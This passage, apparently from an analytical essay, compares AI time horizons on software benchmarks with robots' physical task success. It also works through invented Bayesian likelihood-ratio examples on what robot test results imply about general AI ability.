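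Driving was also the only field in the comparison with data from ordinary use. METR expects every benchmark to be easier than the real work it represents, because benchmark tasks take few resources to run and score, so developers can train for them. Part of the gap between software and driving could come from comparing benchmark results with data from ordinary use.

None of this gives a time horizon for handling objects, and a meaningful one may not exist. A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for the machine. METR excludes a test from its main analysis if that relationship is too weak, as it is for questions about videos. A person takes about the same few seconds to place a block as to place a puzzle piece, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded 95% of the time with the block and 10% with the puzzle piece. METR would like task-by-task results from RLBench, a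 simulated robot-arm test, to find out how strong the relationship is there.

### Software horizons since then

Software has continued to improve quickly. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes and the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

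*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is METR's latest update. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's account.

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than their lengths. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

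Time horizons are much shorter on real-world research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The OpenAI horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted.

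Robots' performance in real homes is probably more fairly compared with AI models' performance on real software projects, because both involve untidy work that nobody designed as a test. Software is still well ahead on that comparison, but comparing robots in real homes with models on tidy programming tasks exaggerates how far physical ability lags.

### Cost and demand

Economists who study automation tend to be less interested in either kind of intelligence. They think robot purchases depend mostly on costs and demand, so they don't see a boom in robot sales as a sign of AI progress.

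This argument is largely right about installations and shipments, and it is a good reason to ignore most sales figures. It isn't a reason to ignore robots altogether, because it doesn't apply to success rates, which higher wages don't raise. Cost also depends on ability in the long run, since a robot that needs fewer people to step in when it fails is cheaper to use.

### A worked example

The likelihood ratio quantifies the difference between sales and tests as evidence. Suppose an observer gives a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, to the claim that the best robots have general physical ability, meaning that they can do most ordinary manual jobs without help in places they have never been. All the probabilities below are invented.

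| Observation | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | The 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid shipments quadruple in a year | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 11% |
| Shipments don't quadruple | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 7% |
| The best robot completes most of 300 unannounced jobs in unseen homes | 80% | 2% | 40 | 82% |
| The best robot takes the same test and fails | 20% | 98% | 0.20 | 2% |

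Even a quadrupling of robot shipments would be weak evidence of general ability, because it could easily happen whether or not robots have that ability. Passing a test on jobs the developer didn't know about in advance would be much stronger evidence. The developer can't collect demonstrations for those jobs, so a robot without the general ability would almost never pass.

The result depends heavily on keeping the list of jobs secret. If the list leaked and a robot without general ability had a 10% chance of passing, the ratio would fall from 40 to 8, and the observer's probability after a pass would be 47%.

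### From robots to AI in general

Drawing a conclusion about AI as a whole requires a further inference, and the positions above differ on it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do most intellectual work as well as a skilled person. A robot then takes the test of 300 jobs. The table expresses three of the positions as invented probabilities that the robot passes.

| View of physical skill | Pass if AI has the intellectual ability | Pass if it doesn't | The 50% after a pass | The 50% after a failure |
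|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a test of intelligence | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |
| It is largely separate | 10% | 8% | 56% | 49% |
| It is late but will follow | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |

A robot's failure is strong evidence for someone who regards physical skill as a test of intelligence, while either result is little evidence for someone who thinks the two are separate. For someone who expects robots to follow later, a pass is strong evidence and a failure is weak evidence, because robots would often fail this early even if AI's intellectual ability were real. That would change with time. If AI has the ability and robots are still failing in ten years, either the 30% was too low a figure for that date or the theory was wrong.

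GPT-6 Astra's record is hard to reconcile with the first row. The model nearly saturates a test of research mathematics but can't reliably place a puzzle piece, as one would expect if intellectual skill could advance far ahead of physical skill. The second row doesn't fit well with what happened in the autumn of 2026, when new general models made robots much better at following unfamiliar instructions, although robot-specific training may account for part of that improvement. The third row fits both facts best, but its numbers are also invented, and the history of self-driving cars shows that "later" can mean more than a decade.

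How a robot passes or fails a test also affects what the result is evidence of. A pass by a general model with no training on robot movements would be much better evidence about AI at large than a pass by a policy trained on a million hours of housework. A failure at inserting a tube probably reflects slow control, poor depth perception or a lack of touch. But a robot that picks up the object it was told to leave alone has misunderstood the instruction, and the same fault could lead an office assistant to delete the wrong files.
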